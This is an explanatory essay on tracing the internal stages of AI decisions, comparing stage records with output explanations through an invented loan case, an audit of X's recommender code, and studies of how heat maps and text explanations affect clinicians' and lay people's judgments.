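# Tracing the internal stages of AI decisions: what it requires beyond explained outputs and human oversight

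## How an AI decision passes through stages

A decision pipeline is a series of steps, or stages, in which software, statistical models or people turn an input into a decision. Each stage produces a result that later stages use. When a bank handles a loan application, one program may read the applicant's income from a payslip, a second may estimate the risk that she will not repay, and a fixed rule may compare that estimate with a limit before an employee signs off. The applicant sees only a letter approving or refusing the loan, and the employee may see little more. Tracing the decision means following it back through the stages, which is possible only where they left records.

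The final result of an AI decision is a poor guide to what happened at each stage, and a wrong result alone doesn't show where the error began. *Show Me the Answer* (2026) reports counts for a two-stage system that finds a target on a dashboard, a screen full of charts. The first stage crops the picture to one region and the second searches the crop. The first stage failed its own test in 38 cases, yet the final result was still right in 14 of them and wrong in the other 24. The first stage was right in 376 cases, but 150 of those still ended in a wrong result. In 15 of those 150, both stages passed their separate tests and the final result was still wrong, most likely because the crop overlapped the chart enough to count as correct but cut off the part that mattered.

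### Opacity

A system is usually called opaque when people cannot see or follow its workings. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks. Understanding opacity in machine learning algorithms* (2016), which covers applications such as spam filters and credit scoring, separates three causes of opacity. A company or state may keep the system secret, people may lack the technical training to understand it, or the machine-learning method itself may be impossible to understand at the scale on which it operates. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) makes a simpler distinction. Some systems are opaque in practice, because their users lack the means to question them, and some are opaque in principle, because no human, including their developers, is in a position to understand them. The paper puts virtually every system trained on large datasets in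 both groups.

Saying that nobody can understand a model is also a convenient excuse for disclosing little about it. In *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, the law professors Cofone and Strandburg (2026) argue that the debate often overstates technical opacity, since a firm can disclose a good deal about even an inscrutable model, such as what its training data were like. They criticize deliberate opacity, which firms defend by citing trade secrecy or the fear that applicants will game the system. They argue that these defenses can cover for bias or shoddy work.

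Even without secrecy or difficult mathematics, a stage of an AI decision can be impossible to trace because software ordinarily discards an intermediate value once the next step has used it. Nobody can look up that value afterwards unless a programmer arranged to keep it.

Engineers build pipelines in three common forms, and each hides something different.

### Separate modules in a row

Self-driving cars are the textbook example of a decision made in stages. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes the classical design as a chain. Sensors collect camera, radar and laser data, and a localization layer works out where the car is on a map. A perception module detects and classifies the objects around the car and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds, a planning module computes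 a path for the car, and a control layer turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes.

These modules pass along outputs that a person can understand, such as a box around a pedestrian or a projected trajectory. To find out why the car braked, an engineer can check the box and then the trajectory to see which was wrong. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) calls this the main advantage of the design, because it lets engineers pinpoint the module that malfunctioned.

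*Agent Gym* (2026) describes a similar chain of nine stages for processing invoices and similar office documents. A classifier identifies the type of document and an extractor pulls out the data. Four validators then check intake, content, outside facts (such as whether a tax number's check digits add up) and arithmetic. The last three stages sort the line items into standard categories, write the decision and log the case for auditors. Each stage writes its own numbered file. When a validator finds grounds for rejection, the pipeline skips the remaining checks and goes straight to the output, so a rejected invoice may well leave a less complete record than an accepted one.

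In a modular pipeline, though, people can reliably inspect only what passes between modules. A module may contain a neural network that nobody can interpret, or be a product that the firm bought and never examined. According to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the survey behind the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) found that third parties supply 53% of the AI systems that the responding firms consider most important. Only 24% of firms said they know those systems in depth, and 81% said they rely mainly on the supplier's assurances. These figures are self-reported by about 100 firms.

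### One network from input to result

The second form, which engineers call "end-to-end", replaces the chain of separate stages with a single neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. The network takes the raw input and produces the result. In a car, it turns camera images into steering angles and acceleration. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, the landmark was version 12 of Tesla's driving software, released in 2024, which replaced the whole chain with one network and removed thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

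Training makes such a network hard to read. The training procedure compares the final output with the desired one and passes the error back through every layer. The layers come to compute whatever intermediate quantities serve the final task. These need not include a box around the pedestrian, because training doesn't require one.

*AI Explainability Explained* (2025), by the law firm Debevoise, contrasts large language models with ordinary software. A program built from if-then rules may be very complicated, but a reviewer with enough time can follow each input through the branches to its output. A large language model, a neural network that generates text, converts words into long lists of numbers and transforms them across dozens of layers. Debevoise argues that this process cannot be traced step by step. That is a little too strong, because a computer can log every multiplication the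 network performs. However, the log does not label what the numbers stand for.

*End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) notes that end-to-end systems have fewer components and are typically simpler, but names their lack of interpretability as a particular challenge. The interfaces between modules make a modular system easier to read, but they are also a weakness, because a perception module can score well on its own detection tests and still give the planner little it can use. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) presents the end-to-end approach as a response to that problem, and warns that the term has become overloaded. Many systems called end-to-end keep recognizable internal parts and train them together around the car's final behaviour. The first two forms therefore overlap, and an engineer can't tell from the label alone how much of a system's intermediate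 processing can be inspected.

### An agent that chooses its own steps

In the third form, a language model decides the steps case by case. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* defines agents as language models that use tools, such as a search engine or a calculator, in a loop. Richardson, Meyers and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting*, break the loop into four steps. The agent first interprets the goal. It then plans sub-tasks and calls tools to carry them out. Third, it checks the intermediate results and adapts what it does next. Finally, it stops when it has reached the goal or when the uncertainty passes a set limit.

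The designer of a modular pipeline specifies its stages in advance, whereas an agent's stages take shape during the run and may differ in the next one. In Anthropic's system, a lead agent planned the research and started other agents that searched in parallel. One agent might consult three sources and another ten from the same starting point, and runs differed even when the prompts were identical. When users complained that the agents were missing obvious information, the developers "couldn't see why". The cause could have been bad search queries, poor sources or a failed tool. The engineers could diagnose such failures methodically only after they added tracing to the live system.

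An agent is therefore opaque in two ways. The model inside it is a neural network, and the agent's path is unknown until the agent has taken it. Richardson and colleagues add that each additional agent makes a system harder to audit or reproduce. But an agent is in one respect easier to follow than a single driving network. Its search queries and the documents they return are mostly in plain language, so a person can read them if someone has kept them.

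Firms accept the added complexity because it can produce better results. Richardson and colleagues used synthetic cases to compare three ways of deciding on small businesses' insurance applications: a language model alone, a model that first looked up passages in the underwriting guidebook, and a pipeline of several agents that also checked outside data and worked through the rules one at a time. The pipeline did best, and it gained most where information was missing or a rule took several steps to apply. Its agents had fairly limited autonomy, since the designers had defined the steps in advance and uncertain cases went to a human. That caution seems typical of finance. According to 凤凰网's report on the Bank of England survey, 80% of firms had put AI agents to use and 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy.

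### An invented loan application

In this invented example, a woman applies to a bank for a loan, and her application passes through four stages: a document reader, a scoring model, a threshold rule and a loan officer who signs. Her payslip shows 3,100 euros a month, but the document reader outputs 310.

The scoring model works with log-odds. If *p* is the probability that the applicant will default, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*), and the bank's model computes them as

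log-odds of default = 1.0 − 0.9 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) + 0.5 × (missed payments)

Higher income lowers the predicted risk, and missed payments raise it. The formula *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)) converts log-odds *z* to a probability. The applicant has never missed a payment. With the misread income of 0.31 thousand, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.279 = 0.721, which gives a default probability of 0.673. With her true income of 3.1 thousand, the log-odds are 1.0 − 2.79 = −1.79, which gives a probability of 0.143. The threshold rule refuses any application with a default probability above 0.30.

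| Stage | What happened | With the true income |
|---|---|---|
| Document reader | 310 euros a month | 3,100 euros a month |
| Scoring model | default probability 0.673 | default probability 0.143 |
| Threshold rule (limit 0.30) | refuse | accept |
| Loan officer | signs the refusal | signs the approval |

An applicant with no missed payments clears the limit at about 2,050 euros a month, and this one earns a thousand more. Yet the scoring model computed the right probability for an income of 310, and the rule worked as the bank wrote it. The applicant would spot the error immediately if someone showed her the income figure. PyKale's *Process transparency*, which also uses a loan example, treats knowledge of the input data as necessary for recognizing an erroneous decision.

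The stages that can be traced depend on how the pipeline is built. If the bank had trained a single network to go straight from the scanned payslip to a yes or a no, there might be no 310 to find. An agent might have compared the payslip with a bank statement on one run and skipped the comparison on the next.

Real lending follows much the same stages as the invented example. Debevoise describes a mortgage application in which an algorithm produces a score and a recommendation, and a human underwriter then agrees or disagrees. The European Central Bank (ECB) held workshops with 13 banks in 2025. Ten of them used AI for credit scoring, generally to support a human decision, though some automated small retail loans (ECB, *AI workshops with banks 2025*, 2025). Most said they could explain in detail how their systems reach decisions, while some could name the risk drivers behind a result but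 could not describe the detailed process. The example's scoring formula, a logistic regression, is simpler than the tools banks usually use. Singh, Schupbach and colleagues (2025) report in *AI's impact on banking* that the banks relied mainly on models built from decision trees, and that it was still unclear whether logistic regression counts as AI under European law.

None of those banks used generative AI for credit scoring at the time. Lenders have since begun to test or use language models for related tasks. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) presents a prototype at Erste Bank that checks corporate loan applications against the bank's lending policies. In *MortarBench*, Toles, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that mortgage lenders have begun to use language-model agents alongside their loan officers. Toles and colleagues asked seven models questions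 about synthetic bank statements and applicant profiles. The best model scored 80.8% on a measure that penalizes both false inclusions and omissions. They reviewed 36 of that model's wrong answers by hand and found that it had failed to match values properly in ten of them, for example by accepting rent payments that exceeded the total on the applicant's form.

It is just as easy to imagine one agent misreading the size of a number it receives from another. In the consumer-loan pipeline of *Janus* (2026), an intake agent turns the application into data, with the amount in euro cents, and an underwriter agent decides on the loan. One version of the underwriter's instructions leaves out the only sentence that gives the unit. The underwriter then has to work out from the original application text and the name of the data field, "amount_minor", that 500000 means five thousand euros.

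The refused applicant, or a regulator acting for her, could demand any of three things from the bank. The first is an explanation of which facts counted against her. The second is a review by someone with the power to reverse the decision. The third is a record of every stage: the 310 that the reader produced, the probability that the model computed from it, the rule and the limit in force that day, and the name of the officer who signed.

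## What it means to trace a stage

The applicant's demand for a record of every stage depends on what counts as a stage and on what the bank has to keep about each one. For a single run of a pipeline, one can write a stage as a function:

*r* = *f*(*x*, *v*, *s*, *u*)

Here *x* is the stage's input, *v* the version of the model or program, *s* its settings, *u* any random numbers it used, and *r* the stage's result. The input usually includes the results of earlier stages. Randomness matters most for language models, which typically pick each word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same question can get different answers.

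A stage record holds these items for one run, along with the time and the name of the person or program that acted. A trace is the set of stage records from one run, linked to show which stages used each result. In the loan example, the document reader's record would hold the scanned payslip, the reader's version and settings, and the output of 310. The scoring model's record would hold the 310 as its input and point back to the document reader's record. Without that link, a log with 310 in one file and 0.673 in another could not show whether an employee had typed in a different income in between.

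Engineers had defined traceability before anyone applied the term to AI. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026) quotes the software standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, which defines it as the degree to which one can establish a relationship between items, especially where one item precedes another. In practice, organizations approximate this with ticket numbers, build numbers and consistent identifiers. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) sets a stricter requirement for an AI agent that can read files and send messages. If the agent sends the wrong message, an investigator should be able to reconstruct the inputs, intermediate decisions, memory and tool calls behind it, and find the step that introduced the problem.

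### Logging, replaying and explaining

People who ask for a traceable stage may want to log it, replay it, or explain its result. Logging a stage means keeping its record after the run. Replaying it means running it again from the record, either unchanged or with one item altered. Explaining its result means saying why the stage produced that result from its input.

A bank may be unable to replay a stage that it has logged. Suppose it replaces its document reader and deletes the old version. The 310 is still in the log, but nobody can run the old reader to check whether it makes the same mistake on other payslips. *From Observability to Significance in Distributed Information Systems* (2019) compares this to a river, which an observer can trace to its source but cannot make flow backwards. Replay can also recover a missing log entry. If the bank kept the payslip and the old reader, and the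 reader uses no randomness, running it on the payslip again will produce the 310.

Replaying an agent takes more, because its later steps depend on chance as well as on earlier steps. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, demonstrates the difficulty with an invented chain of four steps, each producing 0 or 1. The second step retrieves something and comes out 0 or 1 with equal probability. The fourth copies the retrieval's result 90% of the time and reverses it otherwise. The first and third steps are coin flips that nothing else uses. The outcome is

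*y* = 0.5 × (retrieval) + 0.5 × (fourth step)

In the recorded run, both of these steps produced 1, so *y* = 1.

To find out which step mattered, an investigator redraws one step at random and measures how far the outcome moves on average. If every later step also gets fresh random numbers, redrawing either the useless first step or the retrieval lowers the average outcome from 1 to 0.5, because the retrieval gets a new coin flip in both cases. If the later steps reuse the random numbers from the original run, redrawing the first step changes nothing, while redrawing the retrieval still lowers the average to 0.5. The investigator can make this second comparison only if the record includes the randomness. Saving the random seed, the number that starts a program's random sequence, isn't enough, because servers process several users' requests together and the grouping can affect the results.

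A zero effect in a single replay, even a perfect one, doesn't prove that a step did nothing. In about one run in ten, the fourth step reverses the retrieval's result, so the two halves of the formula cancel and the outcome is 0.5 whatever the retrieval produced. Replay then gives the retrieval an effect of exactly zero, although the retrieval directly supplies half of the outcome. This result comes from a constructed chain rather than a deployed agent, and Mahale chose the equal weights as a worst case, since the exact cancellation disappears with any others.

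*Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (Chen, Liu and Fayek, 2026) distinguishes traceability, which concerns whether someone can reconstruct how a pipeline used its data, from explainability, which concerns whether and how people can interpret a model's decisions. The bank could log and replay the misreading of the payslip many times without learning why the reader lost a zero. It needs that explanation to repair the reader, but the applicant doesn't need it. The plain log is most useful to her, because anyone who compares 310 with the payslip can see the mistake.

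### Where the idea comes from

Scientists record where their data came from and how they processed it so that others can reproduce the results. In *Decision Provenance*, Singh, Cobbe and Norval (2018) proposed using the same methods to hold people and organizations accountable for automated decisions. They define decision provenance as the use of such records to expose decision pipelines, including the inputs leading to a decision and its effects.

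The paper focuses on pipelines that run through several organizations. In one example, sensor readings feed a predictive model, which writes to a database. Another process queries the database and passes the result to a second model, which triggers an action. A different firm may run each part, and each firm usually can't track the data after they leave its system. When the action turns out badly, the cause may be a faulty sensor, a designer's poor choice of data or a model used in the wrong setting. To help distinguish these causes, the paper proposes recording system settings, staff actions and the legal entity behind each part. It offers a concept and a research agenda, not a working system.

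*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) widens the idea by drawing on English administrative law, under which courts review how public bodies reach their decisions. The law treats a decision as a process that begins well before the decision itself and extends to its consequences. The paper's framework, reviewability, therefore requires records of the system's commissioning, the selection of its training data and its testing, as well as records of individual decisions. For the loan, these would include who set the limit at 0.30 and whether anyone had tested the document reader on payslips like the applicant's.

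Much of this information goes missing because the people who run a system don't think to write it down, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". They also warn that an incomplete record can direct suspicion to the wrong place. If the bank had kept only the default probability of 0.673, an investigator might well blame the scoring model, even though it worked correctly. But if an organization records and discloses everything, the relevant entry may be impossible to find. Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021), in *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, say that what an organization records should be relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to the people who will receive it.

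*Outlining Traceability* (Kroll, 2021) examines how AI principles and policy documents around the world use the word "traceability". Kroll says traceability covers how a system worked, how people created it and for what purpose. Kroll compared the resulting requirements with the tools available to meet them and found gaps. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar usage in law and policy, where tracing a system's behaviour means linking that behaviour to design choices, data and responsible people.

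A trace of one run is narrower than any of these, and the version number links it to them. The record of the applicant's case needs to identify which version of the document reader the bank used that day. Other documents can then show who built that version, how they tested it and why the bank bought it.

### Whether a record is usable and true

A bank could keep a record of every stage and still leave the applicant with nothing she can use. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, studies records of decisions that settle an open question, such as whether a company may publish an image in a campaign, and separates four properties of such a record:

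- Conformance means that a record passes mechanical checks: the required fields exist, they contain something, and they don't contradict one another.
- Adequacy means that the record, together with whatever it cites, is specific enough for someone to understand the decision, see how far it reaches, challenge it, and either work it out again or learn why nobody can.
- Fidelity means that the record is true of how the decision was made.
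- Merits concern whether the decision was right.

Brandes calls a record sufficient if it has adequacy and fidelity. The decision itself may still be wrong, and the loan shows why the definition allows this. An entry of 310 has fidelity because the reader did output 310, even though the applicant earns 3,100. The refusal is wrong, and someone can discover that because the record faithfully shows the false income.

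To see how much a computer can check, Brandes wrote three synthetic records and made 164 copies, each with one defect. The first check was a schema, a formal template for the structure of a file.

| Defect in the copy | Copies | Rejected by the schema |
|---|---|---|
| Required section deleted | 51 | 51 |
| Answer left empty | 60 | 0 |
| Field required for that type of case deleted | 23 | 0 |
| Parts of the record contradict one another | 30 | 0 |

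Three further checks caught the remaining 113, which they were bound to do because Brandes had designed both the checks and the defects. The overall share of 51 in 164 therefore reflects the chosen mix of defects and can't be generalized to real records. A more informative result is that the schema accepted a record with no claim, no rule, no reasons, no limits and no way to challenge the decision. Five example records supplied with the format passed all four checks although they were mostly template text. A dispute over a data label and the admission of a piece of software had the same generic route for a challenge.

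A false record also passed every check. In the true version, people labelling an item for a dataset had disagreed, and a reviewer settled the disagreement. Brandes rewrote the dissenting vote as agreement and described the decision as unanimous, changing 15 values in all. No check of the record alone could detect the change, because a true record might look the same. Someone would have to compare the record with the labelling platform's own log, which the reviewer did not write.

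By contrast, a careful reader can find a bad decision in a true record. In another constructed case, the rule was to flag changes to a clinical trial's main outcome made after enrolment began. The system flagged a change made before enrolment began, because it had read the start date without comparing it with the date of the change. The record passed all four checks, but it listed both dates and the rule, so anyone who reapplied the rule would get a different answer.

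The European Union's Digital Services Act requires hosting services to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict content or accounts. Online platforms also send their statements to a public database. For real records, Brandes took one statement from each of 25 platforms, including Reddit, Airbnb and several national marketplaces. A language model graded the statements on the questions a decision record should answer, and Brandes checked the grades.

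All 25 statements named the platform and stated the restriction. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule, although the form has a field for this. On a stricter reading, the number rises to 24, and the only exception is a statement about a browser extension that had requested two named permissions it did not use. None of the 25 stated whether anyone could re-derive the decision or how to challenge it. Information on how to challenge the decision is missing partly because the database has no field for it. The law requires that information in the notice to the user, which Brandes did not examine.

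One platform had filled the mandatory field for the facts of the case with "VIDE", French for "empty". Another admitted it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision instead so the upload would go through. Twenty-five statements are far too few to estimate rates in a database of more than 4.7 billion, but these two show how a platform can fill a mandatory field without supplying the required information.

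### Hard cases for the definition

The formula at the start of this section applies easily to a document reader or a scoring model, but less well to other parts of a pipeline.

An end-to-end driving network has no modules, so it counts as one stage. Its record would hold the camera images, the network's version and the steering angle. An engineer might be able to replay the decision from this record, but couldn't tell from it whether the network had failed to detect a pedestrian or had misjudged her speed. Dividing the network into its smallest parts doesn't solve this. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020) notes that one could in principle trace every artificial neuron's response to an image and still not know how much each neuron contributed or why the network classified the image correctly. A useful division has to follow quantities that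 mean something to people, and researchers have to look for these among the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally.

A person can also be a stage. Unlike software, the loan officer has no fixed version that the bank can rerun. If the bank asks her again a month later, she may remember the case and have reason to defend her answer. Her signature alone doesn't show whether she looked at the income figure, but the bank can record what was on her screen, the rule she applied, her decision and her reasons. Brandes would have the record state that this stage involved a judgment that nobody can repeat, so that readers don't mistake it for a calculation. The reasons should also date from the time of the decision. Courts in the United States judge a government agency on the grounds it gave when it acted and distrust justifications it supplies later.

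Skipped steps are hard to trace because they leave no record. If an auditor of the invoice pipeline in *Agent Gym* finds no file for the arithmetic check, the pipeline may have skipped the check after an earlier rejection, the check may have run without saving its result, or someone may have deleted the file. The trace therefore needs to record each skip and the rule that caused it. This works only where the designer fixed the steps in advance. If an agent chooses its own steps and never compares a payslip with a bank statement, its log shows no gap, because nothing required the comparison.

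Finally, the bank could define its whole lending process as a single stage, with the application as input and the refusal as result. That would satisfy the definition, but the applicant would learn nothing that wasn't in the letter. The refusal could equally result from a misread payslip, a faulty scoring formula or a limit that someone set too low. Recording the 310, the 0.673 and the 0.30 makes it possible to tell these faults apart. A reasonable test is that the stages are too coarse if two faults that need different repairs could leave the same record.

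The same problem arises in model training. Chen and colleagues object that logs of coarse stages, such as preprocessing and training, can't show whether a pipeline used a particular person's data. Their own system records events for each training example, but its log grows with every event.

### Why a published design is not a trace

A company that faces demands for transparency may offer to publish its code. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency that help in judging that offer. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the general rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out the algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with the actual data and hardware. Having one doesn't guarantee either of the others. For example, if cosmic rays corrupt the data of a telescope carried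 by a balloon, examining the algorithm and the code won't reveal it. Likewise, the bank could publish its scoring formula and all its software without the applicant learning about the 310.

The social network X provides an unusually good test of this kind of tracing. In 2023 it published much of the code for its recommender, the system that selects and orders posts for each user, and in September 2025 it released a major update. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited the updated code, which has roughly 615,000 lines. They started from the finished "For You" timeline and traced each decision back through the components and data behind it, until they either reached its origin in the published code or needed something outside that code to continue.

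The recommender works in four stages. The first gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from elsewhere. Ranking models then predict how the user will react to each candidate. Filters run before and after the ranking to remove posts that are too old, already seen or unsafe. In the last stage, the system mixes the ranked posts with advertisements and other items.

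Bekavac and Mayer followed a hypothetical reply through the code. A user with a paid blue checkmark wrote it, and the system scores it for a viewer who doesn't follow that user. The system finds the reply through one of about 35 sources. It checks that the reply is less than 48 hours old and not a duplicate, and that the viewer hasn't already seen it. It then attaches information from outside services, including the author's checkmark, a measure of how well the reply matches the viewer's interests and, if a switch is on, labels from X's language model Grok.

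A ranking model called Navi next predicts the probabilities of 15 kinds of reaction, such as a like or a repost. The system multiplies each probability *p* by a weight *w* and adds up the products. The code then reduces the total by a quarter because the viewer doesn't follow the author, and by another quarter because the post is a reply:

score = 0.75 × 0.75 × Σ *w* × *p* = 0.5625 × Σ *w* × *p*

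If further switches are on, four filters remove posts that Grok has labelled as gore, adult content, spam or violence. The remaining posts can go into the timeline.

An outsider can follow this path but cannot compute the reply's score. Navi is not in the release. The code lists 30 weights, all zero by default, which would give every post a score of zero. X sets the real values elsewhere and can also override the two factors of 0.75. The auditors sorted components into four classes by how much an outsider can inspect, and found 13 places where running code depends on something missing from the release.

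| Class | What the release contains | What is missing at the 13 points |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and its values | Nothing |
| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values in use | The 30 ranking weights; the switches for Grok and other components; job settings and data for a reputation score |
| III. Interface only | A call to something kept elsewhere | Two ranking models; the service behind the interest scores; the prompts and model behind Grok's labels; Grok's topic codes; the contents of an index of older videos |
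| IV. Opaque | Little more than a name | The definitions of Grok's labels; the source of a list of "evergreen" posts; the source of other verification badges; an entire video product |

The 48-hour limit belongs to the first class, while the components that most influence which posts a user sees, and in what order, belong to the third and fourth classes.

The release also contains code that the working pipeline never runs. The 2023 version multiplied the scores of accounts with the paid checkmark by 4 for their followers and by 2 for everyone else. By 2025 those boosts had either disappeared or sat in unused files, though the checkmark is still an input to the ranking model, with an unknown effect. Bekavac and Mayer found 36 references to missing parameters in unused files, and would have counted them as further gaps if they hadn't checked whether anything still called that code. Without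 this check, a reader could also report a boost that X had already abandoned.

If X filled all 13 gaps, outsiders would have a far better description of the system but still no record of how it handled any one post. X can change the settings at any time and use different values for different groups of users. Grok labels each post once, and the system stores the label. An auditor who ran Grok on the same post again might get a different label, so they would need the stored one to explain the original decision. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the published code. Bekavac and Mayer limit their findings to the released code for these reasons. They did not analyse the separate, rewritten version that X published in January 2026.

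A trace of the reply would include the source that supplied it, the information attached to it, the version of Navi, the predicted probabilities, the weights in force at the time, any Grok labels, the filters that ran and the final position in the timeline. It would also have to distinguish the values the system used from those it only computed. For instance, Grok can label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label is used only for statistics, and the auditors found nothing in the release that uses it to filter or rank posts.

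Reading such a trace still requires knowing the design. Grok can mark a post as "low quality", but the release does not define the term. A viewer who found that label in the complete record of the reply would know that the system had applied it, but could not judge whether the post deserved it.

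## Stage records compared with explanations of the output

If the refused applicant asks the bank why it turned her down, she will probably get an output explanation, an account of why the result came out as it did. Such an explanation is usually produced after the decision, without a record of the stages. Common methods for producing one are feature attribution, counterfactual statements and, for images, heat maps.

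### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution splits a model's output into amounts, one for each input. The standard method uses the Shapley value, which game theorists devised to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members. *CredWise* (2026), a design for a credit-risk system, gives the formula as

*f*(*x*) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢ

Here φ₀ is the base value, the model's average output, and φᵢ is the contribution of input *i*. To find φᵢ, a program starts with every input unknown and reveals them one at a time. It notes how far the expected output moves when it reveals input *i*, then averages that movement over every possible order. The order matters if inputs interact, for example if a missed payment counts for more at a low income. In a linear model such as the bank's log-odds formula they don't interact, and the calculation shrinks to

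φᵢ = *w*ᵢ × (*x*ᵢ − average of *x*ᵢ)

where *w*ᵢ is the weight of the input. Suppose the bank's applicants earn 2,500 euros a month on average and have missed 0.4 payments.

| Part of the score | Calculation | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Base value | 1.0 − 0.9 × 2.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 | −1.05 |
| Income | −0.9 × (0.31 − 2.5) | +1.971 |
| Missed payments | 0.5 × (0 − 0.4) | −0.2 |
| Total | | 0.721 |

The total is the score the model computed for her. Her clean payment record helped a little, and her income accounts for the whole refusal. The bank can therefore give "income too low" as the reason, which is true of the scoring model because it received an income of 310 euros. The applicant earns 3,100 euros, but the explanation doesn't tell her that her payslip was misread.

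*The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked experts what European data protection law requires of an explanation, used a similar display. The display started from an average score of 0.3 for "bad credit" and showed how one applicant's details raised the score to 0.68.

The amounts also depend on choices unrelated to the applicant. If the bank compared her with customers who earn 1,500 euros on average, income would contribute 1.071 instead of 1.971, and the base value would rise by the amount income lost. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) studies the same weakness in SHAP, the most widely used software for these calculations. Sorting a value into a range before it reaches the model can make that input look more or less important. In one of the paper's examples, two versions of the data produced different explanations for the same refused loan.

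### Stating what would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have produced a different decision. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that it would have approved her loan at an income of about 2,050 euros, which meets its limit. This figure comes from solving 1.0 − 0.9 × income = −0.847, where −0.847 is the log-odds for a probability of 0.30.

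This would help her more than "income too low", because she earns a thousand euros more than the stated requirement and would know that something had gone wrong. But if the bank told her, just as truthfully, that she needed another 1,740 euros a month, she would conclude that it lends only to people who earn 4,840. Even with the better wording, she wouldn't know whether the document reader had failed or an employee had opened the wrong file.

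Many refusals have more than one counterfactual, because different changes can each reverse the decision. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) showed its participants three counterfactuals for each loan request. In the bank's simple model, an applicant with no missed payments can change the result only by changing her income.

### Colouring the parts of an image that mattered

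A heat map marks the regions of an image that contributed most to a result. Grad-CAM, a common method in medical imaging, measures how strongly each pattern detected in one of a network's late layers affects the score for a diagnosis. It then combines maps of where those patterns appear, weighted by their effect, keeps the positive values and stretches the result over the original image. According to *Automated Skin Lesion and Cancer Detection Using Computer Vision*, a review of the field, Grad-CAM may highlight broad regions instead of precise structures. Saliency maps, which score individual pixels, are often noisy and can change substantially after a small change to the image.

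If the bank applied such a method to its document reader, the map might well highlight the income line on the payslip, which is the right place to look. That would seem reassuring even if the document reader had misread the 3,100 printed there as 310.

### Different pipelines with the same explanation

An explanation of the scoring model depends on the model and its input. Earlier stages that produce the same input therefore lead to the same explanation, whatever happened in them.

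| What happened before the scoring | Income passed on | Explanation | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The applicant really earns 310 euros | 310 | Income too low | Nothing |
| The document reader dropped a zero | 310 | Income too low | The reader |
| An employee attached another customer's payslip | 310 | Income too low | The applicant's file |
| The reader got 3,100 and a later program divided it by ten | 310 | Income too low | The later program |

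Assuming no missed payments, the probability of 0.673 and the refusal are also the same in all four rows. A record of the payslip and of each stage's result would distinguish the rows, but more detail about the scoring model would not.

Explanations of the output can also miss how a single model works internally. The general version of SHAP needs only the model's outputs for a selection of inputs, so two programs that always give the same outputs will get the same contributions, even if one computes a formula and the other looks up answers in a table. An engineer could instead apply attribution to the whole pipeline, though dividing responsibility for the output among several stages requires further methods.

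### Whether explanations help people catch errors

An explanation might still help a person notice that a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomized study of 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged how likely each of three diseases was to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw heat maps explaining the predictions. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, according to *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith).

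The clinicians were right 73.0% of the time unaided. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heat maps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heat maps and by 9.1 with them. The heat maps' small advantage in the biased cases could be due to chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points. Even a 7.2-point benefit would not have made up the loss. The heat maps gave a clue to the bias by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density, but most clinicians apparently did not use it.

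Newer trials often replace the heat map with text from a language model. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten of them. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some groups also saw an explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with people's own judgment.

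| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Prediction and text | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Text explanations gave the best average result, a gain of 7.7 points against 4.8 for the prediction alone, but only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the prediction alone, they raised the result by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held at other error rates, text explanations would do more harm than good with an AI that was right less than about 58% of the time. The text could be persuasive even when the AI was wrong. For one harmless mole the AI had called a melanoma, it read "The shape of one half does not match the other half", a recognized warning sign of melanoma.

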